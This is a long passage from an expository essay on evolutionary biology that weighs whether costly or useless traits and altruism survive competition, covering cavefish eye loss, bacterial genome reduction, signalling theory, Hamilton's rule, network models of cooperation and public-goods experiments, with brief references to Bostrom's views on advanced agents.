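Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that the eyes and the parts of the brain that serve them use 15% of the resting metabolism of a 1-gram fish. The share falls to 5% at 8.5 grams, because eyes and brain make up less of a larger fish. *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism* (2014), by the same team, reported that cave fish have lost the daily rise in metabolism that river fish keep even in constant darkness. This saves them 27% of their energy use compared with river fish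 under natural light.

If a trait's selective disadvantage roughly equals its share of the energy budget, as it does for microbes, then even a 5% share is an enormous disadvantage. But this applies only if food limits how many young the fish can raise. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023), in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, report that Charles Breder, who studied the fish in their caves, doubted that they were short of food. Culver and colleagues also point out that cave fish embryos start to build eyes, which later degenerate. Retinal cells keep multiplying and then die, so a cave fish probably saves little energy until it is grown.

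Another blind cave fish may not have lost its eyes mainly to save energy. It belongs to a group of South American fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of an individual's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that the cave-dwelling form produces fields at least as strong as those of its relatives outside, and infers that it has enough food and that saving energy was not the main reason it lost its eyes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the fish uses its electric fields to find its way and might still benefit from saving the energy that useless eyes would take.

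A rival explanation is that cave fish lost their eyes as a by-product of gaining something else. Many of them swim towards anything that vibrates in the water, which helps them catch prey in the dark. They detect the vibrations with sense organs on the skin, some of which are where the eye used to be. In crosses between cave and river fish, those with smaller eyes tend to have more of these organs and respond more strongly to vibration, and the genes for all three traits lie in the same regions of the genome. *Evolution of an adaptive behavior and its sensory receptors promotes eye regression* argues that selection for the feeding behaviour therefore helped to shrink the eyes. The gene *sonic hedgehog* may also link eye loss to a gain in taste buds. It is more active in cave fish embryos, and when researchers raise its activity in river fish, the eyes degenerate and the number of taste buds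 increases.

However, a shared region of the genome can contain two separate genes that happen to be close together. Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, tested the connection in young fish from crosses between the cave and surface forms. Those with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark. The connection may still matter later in life, when the fish develop their response to vibration.

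Simple decay may also have been enough, depending on how long the fish have been underground. Culver and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a broken copy of an unprotected gene has taken over. The estimates here assume an effective population of about 200 and one destructive mutation per 100,000 births. The most thorough dating puts the split between cave and river fish 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, which gives a chance of 80 to 85% for each gene. Another study suggests they split only 20,000 years ago, which lowers the chance to about 3% if a generation lasts five years, or about 30% if it lasts six months, as in the laboratory.

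The best argument for selection is that river fish keep straying into the caves and bringing working eye genes with them. In models that include this migration, mutations can cause blindness without selection only if river fish arrive at a lower rate than new mutations. One analysis of real populations found that genes for blindness needed an advantage of about 1% to spread to every fish. Culver and colleagues conclude that selection and accumulated mutations probably both contributed, and that most experiments were designed to look for only one of them.

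Eye loss is therefore weaker support for the argument from competition than it first appears. The fish may have lost their eyes because eyes used too much energy, but the eyes may instead have shrunk because a different sense improved. In that case, the energy they used may have been irrelevant, and the fish could have lost even an organ that used none.

### Small genomes in very large and very small populations

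Some of the most abundant bacteria in the ocean have unusually small genomes. *Pelagibacter ubique*, which Stephen Giovannoni and colleagues described in 2005, has about 1.3 million base pairs of DNA and 1,354 genes, less than a third as many as *E. coli*. It has hardly any DNA between its genes, but it keeps nearly all of the genes for making its own amino acids. The usual explanation, called streamlining, is that these bacteria live in such huge numbers, in water with so few nutrients, that selection can remove even a short stretch of unused DNA.

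*Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, has an even smaller genome, with about 640,000 base pairs and fewer than 600 genes. Biologists attribute much of this reduction to drift. An aphid passes only a small number of bacteria to each of its young, so every line of *Buchnera* goes through repeated bottlenecks, and lines in different aphids can almost never exchange genes. Slightly harmful mutations can then spread by chance. Cooper contrasts such populations with Lenski's large ones, where selection removes nearly all harmful mutations.

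*Buchnera* no longer needs some of the genes it has lost, because its host supplies what they used to provide. It has also lost genes that would still be useful, including many for repairing DNA. Its proteins have become less stable, and it makes very large amounts of a protein that helps other proteins fold, probably to compensate.

A small population therefore only partly protects valued traits, because the same drift that lets traits persist when they slightly reduce fitness can also eliminate useful ones by chance. We cannot infer how hard an organism has had to compete from the number of genes it has lost.

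The contrast between the two kinds of bacteria may be less sharp than biologists once thought. In 2022, Chen and colleagues estimated that *Prochlorococcus*, another abundant ocean bacterium with a small genome, has an effective population size of only about 17 million, and argued that drift has been important in its evolution too. Selection could still act on useless DNA in a population of that size. For the 1,000 useless base pairs in the previous section's table, the population size times the reduction in fitness is about 50, well above the level at which drift outweighs selection.

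### By-products and the strength of the link

Gould and Lewontin introduced the idea of spandrels in 1979 to criticise a habit among biologists of dividing an organism into traits and inventing a purpose for each one. They argued that many features instead follow from how the whole body is built. Gould later gave the example of snails, whose shells grow as a tube coiled around an axis. The coiling leaves a space along the axis whether or not the snail uses it, and a few species keep their eggs there.

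Lenski's bacteria show how by-products can survive, and even improve, under intense competition. Cells use many of the same chemical intermediates to break down food and to build new cell parts, so Cooper had reason to expect that bacteria grown on glucose would keep some of the machinery for other foods. Some mutations also improved the system that brings glucose into the cell. Because this system takes in several other sugars too, selection for growth on glucose improved growth on sugars the bacteria had never encountered.

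Some links between traits are harder to break than others. The empty space in a coiled shell follows from geometry, and a snail cannot get rid of it without changing how it grows. Links that come from a shared gene can be easier to break, because another gene may take over one of the two functions.

### Signals and ornaments

Some conspicuous and burdensome traits persist because other animals respond to them. In 1975, the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a signal such as a peacock's tail is reliable because it is a burden, an idea known as the handicap principle. Most theorists rejected it until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that seemed to vindicate it.

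In Grafen's model, a male's fitness depends on his true quality, how much he advertises, and the quality females believe he has. Advertising lowers his fitness, and being thought of as higher quality raises it. Crucially, Grafen assumes that the same increase in advertising lowers a better male's fitness less, relative to what he gains from females believing he is better. There is then a stable outcome in which better males advertise more and females judge their quality correctly.

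A simplified version with two kinds of male shows why this works. Suppose a male gains 10 units of fitness if females take him for strong, but growing a large tail lowers a strong male's fitness by 4 units and a weak male's by 12. A strong male then has a net gain of 6 units from growing the tail, while a weak male has a net loss of 2, so only strong males grow it. If the tail lowered every male's fitness by 4 units, weak males would grow it too, and females couldn't use it to tell which males were strong.

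Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in *The Handicap Principle: how an erroneous hypothesis became a scientific principle* (2020) that biologists had misread this result, and that Grafen's model does not support Zahavi's claim that signals must be wasteful to be honest. A signal stays honest because cheats would face a worse trade-off than honest signallers do. In the example above, if growing the tail took nothing from strong males and 12 units from weak males, still only strong males would grow it, and none would waste anything.

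Their criticism applies to any population whose members need to trust one another's signals. If honesty required waste, such a population would have to keep some wasteful signals. If it requires only that cheaters gain no net benefit, a less wasteful signal can replace a more wasteful one whenever it becomes available. Either way, a signalling ornament does not count as a trait that reduces its bearer's reproduction overall, since the strong male in the example has more offspring with his tail than he would have without it.

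Ronald Fisher described a process that can favour ornaments even if they don't indicate a male's quality. Suppose some females prefer longer tails, perhaps because slightly longer tails were once useful in flight. They mate with long-tailed males, and their young tend to inherit both the genes for long tails and the genes for preferring them. When long tails spread, the preference spreads too, which gives long-tailed males an even greater advantage in mating. Fisher called this a runaway process. It continues until longer tails reduce survival enough to cancel that advantage.

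An otherwise useless long tail can spread if females prefer it. Suppose that it cuts a male's chance of surviving to breed from 50% to 40%, but that a male who survives with one attracts one and a half times as many mates. A long-tailed male's expected number of matings is then 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a short-tailed male, so the long tail spreads. Without the females' preference, long-tailed males would average 20% fewer matings than short-tailed ones. Later models suggest that the process is fragile, because a female who searches for a particular kind of mate spends time and runs risks. Even a small disadvantage of this kind tends to erode the preference unless something else maintains it.

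### Bostrom's doubts about display

If human dancing and joking work partly as signals, then play, and perhaps consciousness, might survive among advanced agents that still needed to impress one another. Bostrom thinks this is hard to rule out but gives three reasons not to rely on it.

Many of the extravagant displays in nature serve to attract mates, but technologically advanced agents may reproduce without sex. Uploads, for instance, would copy themselves. Fisher's process depends on mating, so it would not operate among such agents, though they might still need signals aimed at allies, customers or enemies.

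Bostrom also expects agents to have better ways of proving their qualities. Professional lenders already look at bank statements and certificates of ownership instead of designer suits and Rolex watches. In future, an auditing firm might inspect an agent directly and certify its claimed ability. Such a certificate would be hard to fake but easy for an honest agent to obtain, which Penn and Számadó consider sufficient for honesty. Their criticism, which came 16 years after Bostrom's essay, therefore strengthens his argument. The argument would fail if agents could not trust the auditors, or if the auditors could not measure a quality without watching it in action.

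Finally, the displays that survive may not be worth having. Bostrom cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great amounts of wealth. Gang violence and the pursuit of expensive fashions may also be signals. Selection would preserve whatever signalled best, regardless of its value to anyone, so a future full of costly display might contain nothing like music or humour.

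### Why many types can coexist

In 1961, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson posed a puzzle that he called the paradox of the plankton. Simple models of competition predict that, once conditions settle, there can be no more species than there are limiting resources. Dozens of species of microscopic algae nevertheless live in the same well-mixed surface water and compete for light and a handful of nutrients. The best competitor should have eliminated the rest. (The AI researcher Beren Millidge has drawn on the same puzzle in an argument about AI.)

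Hutchinson proposed that conditions in a lake change too quickly for any one species to displace the others. A species that thrives in cold, bright water in April may be losing to its competitors by June. Ecologists have since added other explanations, and several involve frequency-dependent selection. For example, viruses and grazing animals that attack the most common species give rarer ones an advantage. Species may also coexist because they need nutrients in different proportions. In laboratory experiments in the 1970s, David Tilman grew two algae together, one that coped better with scarce phosphate and one that coped better with scarce silicate. They coexisted when a different nutrient limited each species, because each species then mainly held back its own growth.

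A similar arrangement evolved from a single ancestor in one of Lenski's flasks, where two types of *E. coli* have lived together for more than 40,000 generations. As Leiby and Marx describe, one type grows quickly on glucose, but many of its cells burst once the glucose runs out. The other grows more slowly on glucose and feeds on the remains. If the slower type becomes rare, each of its cells has plenty of burst cells to feed on, so its numbers recover. Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015), in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, report frequency-dependent interactions in another of the 12 populations.

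Coexistence can also depend on where the competitors live. In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues published an experiment with three strains of *E. coli* that compete like the moves in rock, paper, scissors. One strain makes a toxin and is immune to it, a second is sensitive to the toxin, and a third is resistant. The toxin-maker kills the sensitive strain. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker because making the toxin slows growth. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because the mutations that keep the toxin out also make it harder to take in nutrients.

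Kerr and colleagues grew the three strains together in shaken flasks and on the surface of plates. In the flasks, the toxin reached every cell. The sensitive strain soon died out, and without it nothing held back the resistant strain, which replaced the toxin-maker. On the plates, the researchers moved the bacteria to fresh surfaces without disturbing the pattern of patches, and all three strains survived for the whole experiment. Each strain spread into patches of the strain it could beat and lost ground to the one that beat it, so the boundaries moved but no strain took over. When the researchers instead scrambled the positions at each transfer, the plates lost their diversity much as the flasks had. The populations were large in every case, so the outcome depended on whether cells competed mainly with their neighbours or with the whole population, rather than on the number of cells.

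These cases show that competition need not reduce a population to a single best type, but none of the surviving types had a trait that slowed its growth without helping it. Making toxin and resisting it both slow growth, but each gives an advantage against one of the other strains that makes up for this. Suppose that some members of all three strains also had a gene that lowered their growth by 0.1% and did nothing else, wherever they lived and however common they were. Within each strain, members without the gene would slowly replace nearly all of those with it, while the three strains could go on coexisting indefinitely.

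## Does altruism survive as a population grows?

Altruism lowers the actor's fitness, as a useless gene does by using up energy, but altruism also benefits another agent. It can spread if enough of that benefit goes to other altruists. Whether it survives therefore depends on who receives the help, which may change as a population grows.

### The donation game

Theorists usually study this question with the donation game. A giver loses *c* units so that its partner gains *b* units, where *b* is larger than *c*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, two givers end up with 2 units each and two non-givers with 0. When a giver meets a non-giver, the giver loses 1 and the non-giver gains 3. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because an agent is 1 unit better off not giving, whatever its partner does, yet two givers do better than two non-givers.

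The givers in this section are unconditional, meaning they help every partner regardless of the partner's past behavior. Suppose they make up a share *x* of a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A giver receives *b* with probability *x* and always loses *c*, so it averages *bx* − *c*. A non-giver averages *bx*, which is higher by *c* whatever the values of *x* and *b*.

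If we treat these payoffs as growth rates, the givers decline exactly as any trait with *s* = *c* does under the replicator equation. When *c* is 0.1%, their decline takes the same 9,200 generations as before, even if the recipient of each gift gains a thousand times what the giver loses. Everyone is worse off at the end, since the average payoff falls from nearly *b* − *c* to nearly zero.

Givers are at a slightly greater disadvantage in a small population because no agent can be its own partner. Among ten agents of whom five are givers, a giver has four chances in nine of meeting another giver, and a non-giver has five in nine. This difference adds *b*/(*N* − 1) to the givers' disadvantage, where *N* is the population size. The added disadvantage shrinks towards zero as the population grows, but givers still lose *c* by giving.

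### Hamilton's rule and the Price equation

Random meeting is the worst plausible case for givers. To measure how far a population departs from it, let *r* be the chance that a giver's partner is a giver, minus the chance that a non-giver's partner is one. Givers then receive *rb* more help than non-givers on average and pay *c* for it, so they spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*

This is a form of the rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Hamilton was mainly concerned with relatives, for whom *r* measures genetic relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, because a gene for giving that one sibling inherits from a parent has a one-half chance of being passed to the other too. Selection therefore favours helping a sibling if the benefit is more than twice the cost. The rule also applies to non-relatives, because *r* measures assortment in general, and anything that brings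 givers together makes it positive.

Population size does not appear in the rule, so it can matter only by changing *r*, *b* or *c*. If individuals meet at random, *r* is −1/(*N* − 1), which rises toward zero as the population grows but never becomes positive.

The geneticist George Price published a more general equation in 1970. It applies to any trait and any process, because it is an accounting identity. For a population divided into groups of equal starting size, it can be written as

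change in overall share = Cov(*w*, *x*)/*w̄* + average of (*w* × Δ*x*)/*w̄*

Here *x* is a group's starting share of givers, Δ*x* is the change in that share, *w* is the factor by which the group grows, and *w̄* is the average growth factor. The covariance is positive if groups with a larger share of givers grow more. The last term adds up the changes within groups, where the givers' share normally falls.

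The two terms can pull in opposite directions. Suppose that there are two groups of ten agents.

| | Givers at start | Share | Givers later | Total later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 10 | 80% | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| Group B | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| Both together | 10 of 20 | 50% | 78 | 120 | 65% |

The givers' share fell by 5 percentage points in each group but rose by 15 points overall. In Price's terms, the difference in growth between the groups added 20 points and the losses within them subtracted 5. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* uses the same split to show how a microbial strain can be outcompeted everywhere locally and still increase overall.

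The increase cannot last if the groups stay as they are. Group A will soon make up nearly the whole population, and the givers' overall share will then fall as their share of Group A falls. For the givers to keep gaining, the groups must regularly break up, mix and form again from a few founders each. The fewer the founders, the more the new groups differ. If half the population are givers and four founders start each group, the typical spread in the starting share of givers is 25 percentage points. With 400 founders it is only 2.5 points, which leaves little variation for selection between groups to act on. The number of groups doesn't affect this spread, so a population can keep growing by adding small groups without reducing it. If the groups themselves grow larger, most of the variation that could help the givers is lost.

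### A test with bacteria

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, created the reversal in the laboratory with two engineered strains of *E. coli*. One strain, the producers, releases a molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in any cell it enters, including cells of the other strain, which doesn't make the molecule. Making it slows the producers' growth. The researchers grew mixtures with different starting proportions of the two strains in a medium containing the antibiotic.

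Non-producers outgrew producers in every mixture. But mixtures that began with more producers had more of the shared molecule and grew to larger numbers. Across all the mixtures combined, the producers' share went up.

The experiment shows that the arithmetic works in living cells, but the researchers chose the starting mixtures, so it doesn't show how often groups in nature differ enough, or re-form often enough, for the effect to continue. In *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (2010), the same three researchers used such strains to study Hamilton's rule, whose quantities are very hard to measure in wild animals. The simple form of the rule treats the benefit, *b*, as a constant, but an additional producer of a shared molecule adds little benefit once every cell has enough to resist the antibiotic.

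### Selection on a network

Assortment can also arise without separate groups, if agents deal only with their neighbours and offspring settle close to their parents. In 2006 Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed that selection then favours giving when *b*/*c* is greater than *k*, the number of neighbours each agent has. Allen, Lippner and colleagues later found an exact method for any network, including finite ones (*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, 2016).

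In the model, one agent occupies each point of a network. Every agent plays the donation game with all its neighbours, and its average payoff slightly raises or lowers its fitness, which is called weak selection. Then a random agent dies. Its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, and each succeeds with a probability proportional to its fitness. The new agent has the same type as its parent. Biologists call this death-birth updating. It can also describe learning, where an agent abandons its old behaviour and copies a neighbour, and more successful neighbours are more likely to be copied.

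When an agent dies, its neighbours compete to fill its place with their offspring, so each agent's competitors are two steps away from it. A giver therefore needs a higher average payoff than an agent two steps away. Both payoffs depend on which agents are givers. Because offspring settle next to their parents, agents close together are usually of the same type.

Allen and colleagues measure this similarity in units of time. Suppose that one giver appears in a population of non-givers, and let *T* be the time until one type has taken over. Let *t*₁ be the part of that time during which two neighbours are expected to be of different types, and let *t*₂ and *t*₃ be the corresponding times for agents at the two ends of a random walk of two or three steps. A giver pays *c* for the whole time *T* and receives *b* from a neighbour for *T* − *t*₁. Its competitor two steps away pays *c* for *T* −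 *t*₂ and receives *b* for *T* − *t*₃, since the competitor's own neighbours are three steps from the giver. The giver does better if

−*cT* + *b*(*T* − *t*₁) > −*c*(*T* − *t*₂) + *b*(*T* − *t*₃)

*T* cancels out, which leaves

*b*/*c* > *t*₂ / (*t*₃ − *t*₁)

To find these times, Allen and colleagues trace the ancestry of two agents backwards. Each line of descent wanders across the network like a random walk, and the two agents must be of the same type if their lines meet before reaching the original mutant. On a regular network, where every agent has exactly *k* neighbours and all ties are equally strong, the equations give

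*t*₁ = *N* − 1, *t*₂ = *N* − 2, *t*₃ = *N* + *N*/*k* − 3

The term *N*/*k* appears because a walk of two steps has one chance in *k* of returning to where it began. Substituting the three times gives the condition for a population of *N* agents:

*b*/*c* > (*N* − 2) / (*N*/*k* − 2)

For 100 agents with four neighbours each, *t*₁ is 99, *t*₂ is 98 and *t*₃ is 122, so the benefit has to be more than 98/23, or about 4.3, times the cost. The table compares growing populations in which each agent keeps four neighbours to growing populations in which the number of neighbours also increases.

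| Population size *N* | Threshold with 4 neighbours each | Threshold if a fifth of the population are neighbours | Threshold if everyone is a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 2.7 | none |
| 100 | 4.3 | 33 | none |
| 1,000 | 4.02 | 333 | none |
| 10,000 | 4.002 | 3,333 | none |

When each agent has four neighbours, altruism becomes easier to sustain as the population grows. In a population of ten, the agents two and three steps from a giver are mostly the same agents as its own neighbours, so much of its help reaches its competitors. In a larger network, those competitors rely for help on neighbours who are less likely to be givers. As the network grows, the minimum ratio of the recipient's benefit to the giver's loss at which altruism is favoured falls towards *k*, the number of neighbours. This limit is Ohtsuki's rule, which is equivalent to Hamilton's rule with *r* = 1/*k*.

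If neighbourhoods grow in proportion to the population, the threshold rises without limit. If everyone is everyone else's neighbour, *k* is *N* − 1 and the formula gives −(*N* − 1). This is negative, so no positive ratio is enough. The same is true whenever *k* is at least half the population.

### How strong the network result is

"Favoured" here means only that a single giver has a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant, and a single non-giver a worse one. Suppose there are 100 agents with four neighbours each, a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, and each unit of payoff changes fitness by 0.1%. Allen and colleagues' formulas give a single giver a 1.0085% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant, so selection has changed direction but is still very weak.

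A network with a lower threshold also isn't always better for altruism. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) notes that the critical ratio gives only part of the comparison. The ratio marks the point where selection starts to favor givers, but it doesn't measure how much selection helps them beyond that point.

The proof is exact only when population size is held fixed and the game's effect on fitness approaches zero. In simulations of networks of 100 agents, the predictions remained accurate when giving lowered fitness by 2.5%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the predictions would hold for the same reduction in fitness in a population of billions.

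Few real networks are regular. Allen and colleagues calculated thresholds for 1.3 million randomly generated networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 71% of them, a high enough positive ratio favoured giving, and the ratio required was always greater than the average number of neighbours. The pattern of connections also matters. No ratio favours giving in a star, where all the other agents are connected only to a central hub, but a ratio of 2.5 is enough when two large stars are joined at their hubs.

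Strong partnerships have an even larger effect. Suppose that each agent in a very large population has 101 neighbours. If all the ties are equally strong, the threshold is 101. If one tie is as strong as the other hundred combined, the threshold drops to about 4. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) therefore replaces *k* with an "effective degree", the number of neighbours adjusted for the strength of each tie. The conditions for altruism can thus persist in a huge population where agents have very many contacts, as long as each agent deals mostly with a few of them. In this model, though, those few must also be the ones whose offspring would replace the agent or whose behaviour it would copy.

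### Other ways of updating

The result depends on whether birth or death comes first. Under birth-death updating, one agent from the whole population first reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) proves that weak selection never favours giving in this case, however the givers are arranged on a regular network.

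The times in the previous calculation show why. An agent now competes with its immediate neighbours, so the comparison is one step shorter and the benefit is multiplied by *t*₂ − *t*₁ instead of *t*₃ − *t*₁. On a regular network *t*₂ − *t*₁ is always −1, so a larger benefit puts the giver at a greater disadvantage, because its help goes to the agents that compete with it for space.

Ohtsuki and colleagues also considered agents that compare their own payoff with their neighbours' before deciding whether to copy one of them. For these agents, the threshold in a large population is *k* + 2, a little stricter than before. The right rule depends on the population. A plant whose seeds fill the gap left by a dead neighbour resembles death-birth updating, while a cell that pushes its neighbours aside as it divides is closer to birth-death.

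The outcome in each case depends on whether an agent helps the same individuals it competes with. This also explains a model in which large groups are an advantage. *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation in the spatial public goods* (2011) simulates agents on a square grid who contribute to a common fund, and all members of a group share the returns. Larger groups strongly promote cooperation in this model, particularly when agents play with some others whose strategies they never copy. Adding members to a group therefore need not harm cooperation if the new members share the benefits without being competitors.

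Two papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* lets the game change over time, which requires tracing three lines of descent as well as two. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* models agents who compare themselves with others. Both still derive a critical benefit-to-cost ratio that depends on how long lines of descent take to meet. The method of Allen and colleagues therefore still works, although the details of the threshold change.

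### When chance favours the altruists

All these models keep the number of agents constant. In reality, a population of altruists may grow larger than a population without them, and that changes how easily each can be invaded.

Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, modelled microbes that produce a public good, which benefits every nearby cell, including those that did not help make it. Non-producers reproduce slightly faster, so without chance events they always take over. But producers can maintain a larger population when they live without non-producers, and births and deaths happen at random.

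Suppose at first that producing does not put an individual at a disadvantage. A population of only producers would number 200, and one of only non-producers would number 100. A single producer among 100 non-producers has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over, while a single non-producer among 200 producers has a 1 in 200 chance. Producers are half as likely to be replaced because their population is twice as large.

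If production lowers the birth rate, this advantage has to outweigh the loss. In terms of *N*ₓ, the number of producers that can live alone, and *N*ᵧ, the number of non-producers that can, the condition that Constable and colleagues derive becomes

cost < ln(*N*ₓ / *N*ᵧ) / *N*ᵧ

where the cost is the proportion by which production lowers the birth rate. If producers double the size of the population, the logarithm is 0.69. In a population of 100 non-producers, chance favours producers up to a cost of 0.69%, but in a population of 10,000 only up to 0.0069%. A cost of 0.1%, as in the earlier examples, would be too high once the non-producers numbered about 700. The formula is also an approximation for fairly large populations, so it is least reliable where the effect is strongest.

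In a small population, chance shields a costly trait from selection and also makes producers more likely than non-producers to take over. This advantage shrinks as the population grows, but on a network where each individual has a fixed number of neighbours, growth improves the conditions for givers.

Producers can keep their advantage as the population grows if it is divided into many small patches. Constable and colleagues assume that microbes move between patches so rarely that one type has always taken over a patch before the next migrant arrives. Patches of producers hold more cells, so they send out more migrants. This doubles the reproductive disadvantage that producers can overcome. With many patches, this limit depends on the number of cells in each patch, not the total. In a simulation of 10,000 patches where producers had a 2% reproductive disadvantage, their overall share rose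 smoothly, as if no chance were involved. When the researchers removed the chance events inside patches, the non-producers took over.

If cells or the public good move too freely between patches, the population behaves like a well-mixed one and the effect disappears. Constable and colleagues estimate that the conditions are realistic for baker's yeast, which releases an enzyme that breaks down sucrose into simpler sugars. In an earlier experiment on agar plates, non-producing yeast fell from 1% of the population to undetectable levels after about 800 generations. This decline agrees with the model, but the experiment did not isolate its cause. Producer cells keep some of the sugar for themselves, and on a plate their neighbours are often producers too, so ordinary assortment could account for much of the decline.

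### People on a fixed network

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested whether people cooperate when *b*/*c* is greater than *k*. They arranged players in a ring and connected each to *k* neighbours. In every round, a player could either do nothing or pay 10 points per neighbour (*c*) to give every neighbour a fixed benefit (*b*). Players then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

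In the first experiment, 109 students at Yale played 50 rounds of a game in which each player had two neighbours in a ring and the benefit of cooperating was six times the cost. Sessions averaged about eight players. In some sessions everyone kept the same place in the ring, and in the others the researchers shuffled the places before each round. Cooperation stayed high in the fixed rings and declined in the shuffled ones, even though players in both had the same number of partners and the same payoffs.

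The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online to play 15 rounds. Each player had two, four or six neighbours, and cooperating produced a benefit of two, four or six times its cost. The researchers ran four sessions of about 24 people for each of the nine combinations, only three of which satisfy the rule. In the second half of the game, cooperation held steady in those three and kept falling in the other six. Where the rule was satisfied, cooperators formed clusters, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperation fell in those three combinations when the researchers shuffled the players.

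The condition for finite populations is stricter. With 24 players, the benefit must be more than 2.2 times the cost when each player has two neighbours, and more than 5.5 times when each has four. All three combinations still meet this condition, though the one with four neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio of six does so only narrowly.

Earlier experiments had mostly found that fixed networks made no difference to cooperation. Rand and colleagues point out that most of these experiments did not satisfy the rule, including one with four neighbours and a ratio of three. Two did satisfy a version of it and still found no stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues suggest that one had too few repetitions and that the other hid the payoff rules from the players, which may have led them to try out different choices. Random switching of this kind breaks up clusters of cooperators. In the successful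 conditions of the online experiment, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% elsewhere.

A fixed network isn't enough by itself to sustain cooperation. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, groups began with an average cooperation rate of 69.5%, which fell to 42.8% by round 15 on fixed networks. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* concludes that a network's effect depends on how people revise their behaviour. A low ratio of benefit to cost may explain some of the failures, but people may also decide whether to cooperate based on how many others do, whatever the payoffs.

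That leaves some doubt about why the rule worked for Rand and colleagues. The rule assumes that agents copy successful neighbours without further reasoning. But when *b*/*c* is greater than *k*, the benefit from a single cooperating neighbour also covers everything a player gives. People willing to cooperate as long as they didn't lose by it would produce much the same pattern, for a reason unrelated to evolution.

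### Public goods in groups of 100

Many collective problems involve large groups, in which contributors gain almost nothing from their own contributions. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that the larger a group is, the further it will fall short of providing what its members need. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested the stronger claim that large groups provide almost nothing if the return to each contributor is close to zero.

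Researchers connected four German laboratories by video so that up to 100 people could play together. In each of ten rounds, every player received 120 cents and decided how much to put into a common fund. Each euro in the fund paid a small, equal return to every member of the group. When that return was 2 cents, a contributor in a group of 100 lost 98 cents of every euro contributed, while the group as a whole received €2. The table shows the average share of their money that players contributed. Each row covers eight groups.

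| Group size | Return to each member per euro | Total return per euro | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | €2.00 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 2 cents | €1.20 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 4 cents | €2.40 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 2 cents | €2.00 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 4 cents | €4.00 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

When each euro contributed returned the same amount to every member, groups of 100 contributed slightly more than groups of 60. Doubling that return from 2 to 4 cents raised contributions much more, although a contributor still lost 96 cents of each euro. Weimann and colleagues suggest that people contribute more when it is obvious that everyone would gain if all contributed, and they conclude that large groups can provide a public good in the same way as small ones.

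The results can also be read less hopefully. When each euro in the fund produced €2 in total, groups of 100 contributed half as much as groups of 8 over the whole game and less than a third as much in the last round. Groups of 100 came close to the small groups only when each euro produced €4. Contributions fell steadily in every condition, so they might have dropped further in a longer game.

In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) prevented players from learning by giving them no feedback and forming new groups at random in every round. Cooperation rose as group size increased from 5 to 40. About half the players never cooperated and about 10% always did, while most of the others became somewhat more willing to cooperate in larger groups.

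These experiments did not include selection. A player who gave everything away and earned little was not replaced by copies of a player who kept everything, so we cannot learn from them whether generous people would survive centuries of competition with selfish ones. But people in large groups did start out much more generous than we would predict from the payoffs alone. Weimann and colleagues attribute the later decline to social learning by people who are willing to contribute if others do. These people find that the others give less, and then reduce their own contributions. The givers in the donation game never reduce theirs, so non-givers can exploit them indefinitely.

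## Can reciprocity and punishment work among very many agents?

An agent that remembers how others have behaved can stop helping those who give nothing back, unlike the unconditional givers in the previous section. Over a long relationship, it may then gain at least as much as it gives up by helping, in which case biologists would not call its help altruism. Such reciprocity requires agents to meet again or to learn about one another, and either may become harder as their numbers grow.

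### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play several rounds. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 5 points and the cooperator 0. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

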